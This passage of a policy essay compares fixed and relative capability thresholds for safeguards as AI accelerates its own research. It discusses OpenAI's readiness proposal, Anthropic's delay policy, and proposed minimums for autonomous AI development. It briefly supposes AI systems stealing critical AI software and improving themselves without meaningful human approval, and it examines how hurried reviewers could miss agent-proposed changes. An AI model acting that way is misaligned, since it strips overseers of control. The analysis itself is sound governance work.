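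The guidelines don't cover whether future safeguards will be ready in time. Suppose OpenAI needs eight weeks to prepare each safety case and the time between models falls from 20 weeks to ten. Every case could still pass, but the time to spare would shrink from 12 weeks to two. A relative trigger could prompt OpenAI to hire more safety staff or slow down before a case failed.

### Thresholds that make fast developers wait

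OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 combines fixed capability thresholds with a readiness test, since developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for shared measures of both AI progress and monitoring.

Successive thresholds could enforce a relative limit without anyone measuring how fast research is moving. Suppose the thresholds are 12 months apart at the baseline pace, and a developer needs nine months to prepare the safeguards for each one. At 2.5 times that pace, its models are ready to pass the next threshold after 4.8 months, so the developer has to wait another 4.2 months. It therefore passes one threshold every nine months, which is 1.33 times the baseline rate (12 ÷ 9) and the same limit that the relative trigger gives.

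The wait would shorten if safety work sped up and grow if the developer neglected it. Nobody would have to agree on a historical baseline, separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips, or decide whether an acceleration was substantial.

This works only if the thresholds are well spaced. If they are too far apart, a developer could reach dangerous capabilities before having to demonstrate anything. A single training run might also pass two thresholds at once, so the developer would need to predict the result before starting and have both sets of safeguards ready. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will require some judgement, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how to enforce them and what part governments would play.

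Altman expects readiness to limit progress soon, whatever happens to the proposal. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that in the immediate term "the limiters on progress will be around monitorability and alignment". If he is right, OpenAI's models will improve only as fast as the company learns to monitor and align them.

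### Has anyone proposed a relative threshold?

OpenAI has stated a relative principle but has not changed its self-improvement levels to match it. When the company paused some training in August 2026, Altman said the decision followed from a commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace its ability to ensure safety and alignment, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. This commitment is close to the rule at the start of this section, but it doesn't include a way to tell when capabilities have begun to outpace safety.

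OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also asks whether developers across the field should slow down to study AI more carefully as systems capable of recursive self-improvement get closer. It argues that safety and alignment research could help answer that question, but does not specify how much risk or how little readiness would justify slowing down.

Academic and nonprofit researchers have proposed stronger safeguards for automated research without making the threshold relative. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Cundy, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four minimum safeguards for when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development". One is enough security to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. The threshold depends on what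 AI can do, and safety readiness is part of the response to reaching it, much as in the three companies' policies.

Cundy and colleagues also discuss a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit depends on human control rather than speed, so a company could cross it even while research was slow. It could also stay within the limit during fast research, provided that people really were approving and assisting with the work.

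Cundy and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. If AI agents proposed 1,000 changes a day and one person reviewed them all in eight hours, each would get about 29 seconds. That might be enough time to approve a corrected typo, but hardly a new training method. If the agents later proposed 2,000 changes a day, the company could hire a second reviewer, let AI do some of the checking or approve fewer changes. A count of approvals would not show whether the reviewer had understood the changes, so a test based on this red line would need to sample the decisions and count the errors the reviewer missed.

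### When a rival is not ready either

A relative trigger would restrict the developer that admits it is unready, even if a rival is less ready. If one company reports that its safeguards need nine months and another wrongly claims that it needs only four, the honest company has to slow down first. OpenAI complained in its November proposal that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

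Anthropic's present policy partly avoids this problem, because its promise to delay ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if its safeguards are unfinished. On a purely relative reading, Anthropic would have to wait until the safeguards were ready or the next level was further away. That would be safer if its rivals waited too. If they didn't, Anthropic's models would be better protected, but the most capable models might soon belong to a company that had never acknowledged that its safeguards were behind.
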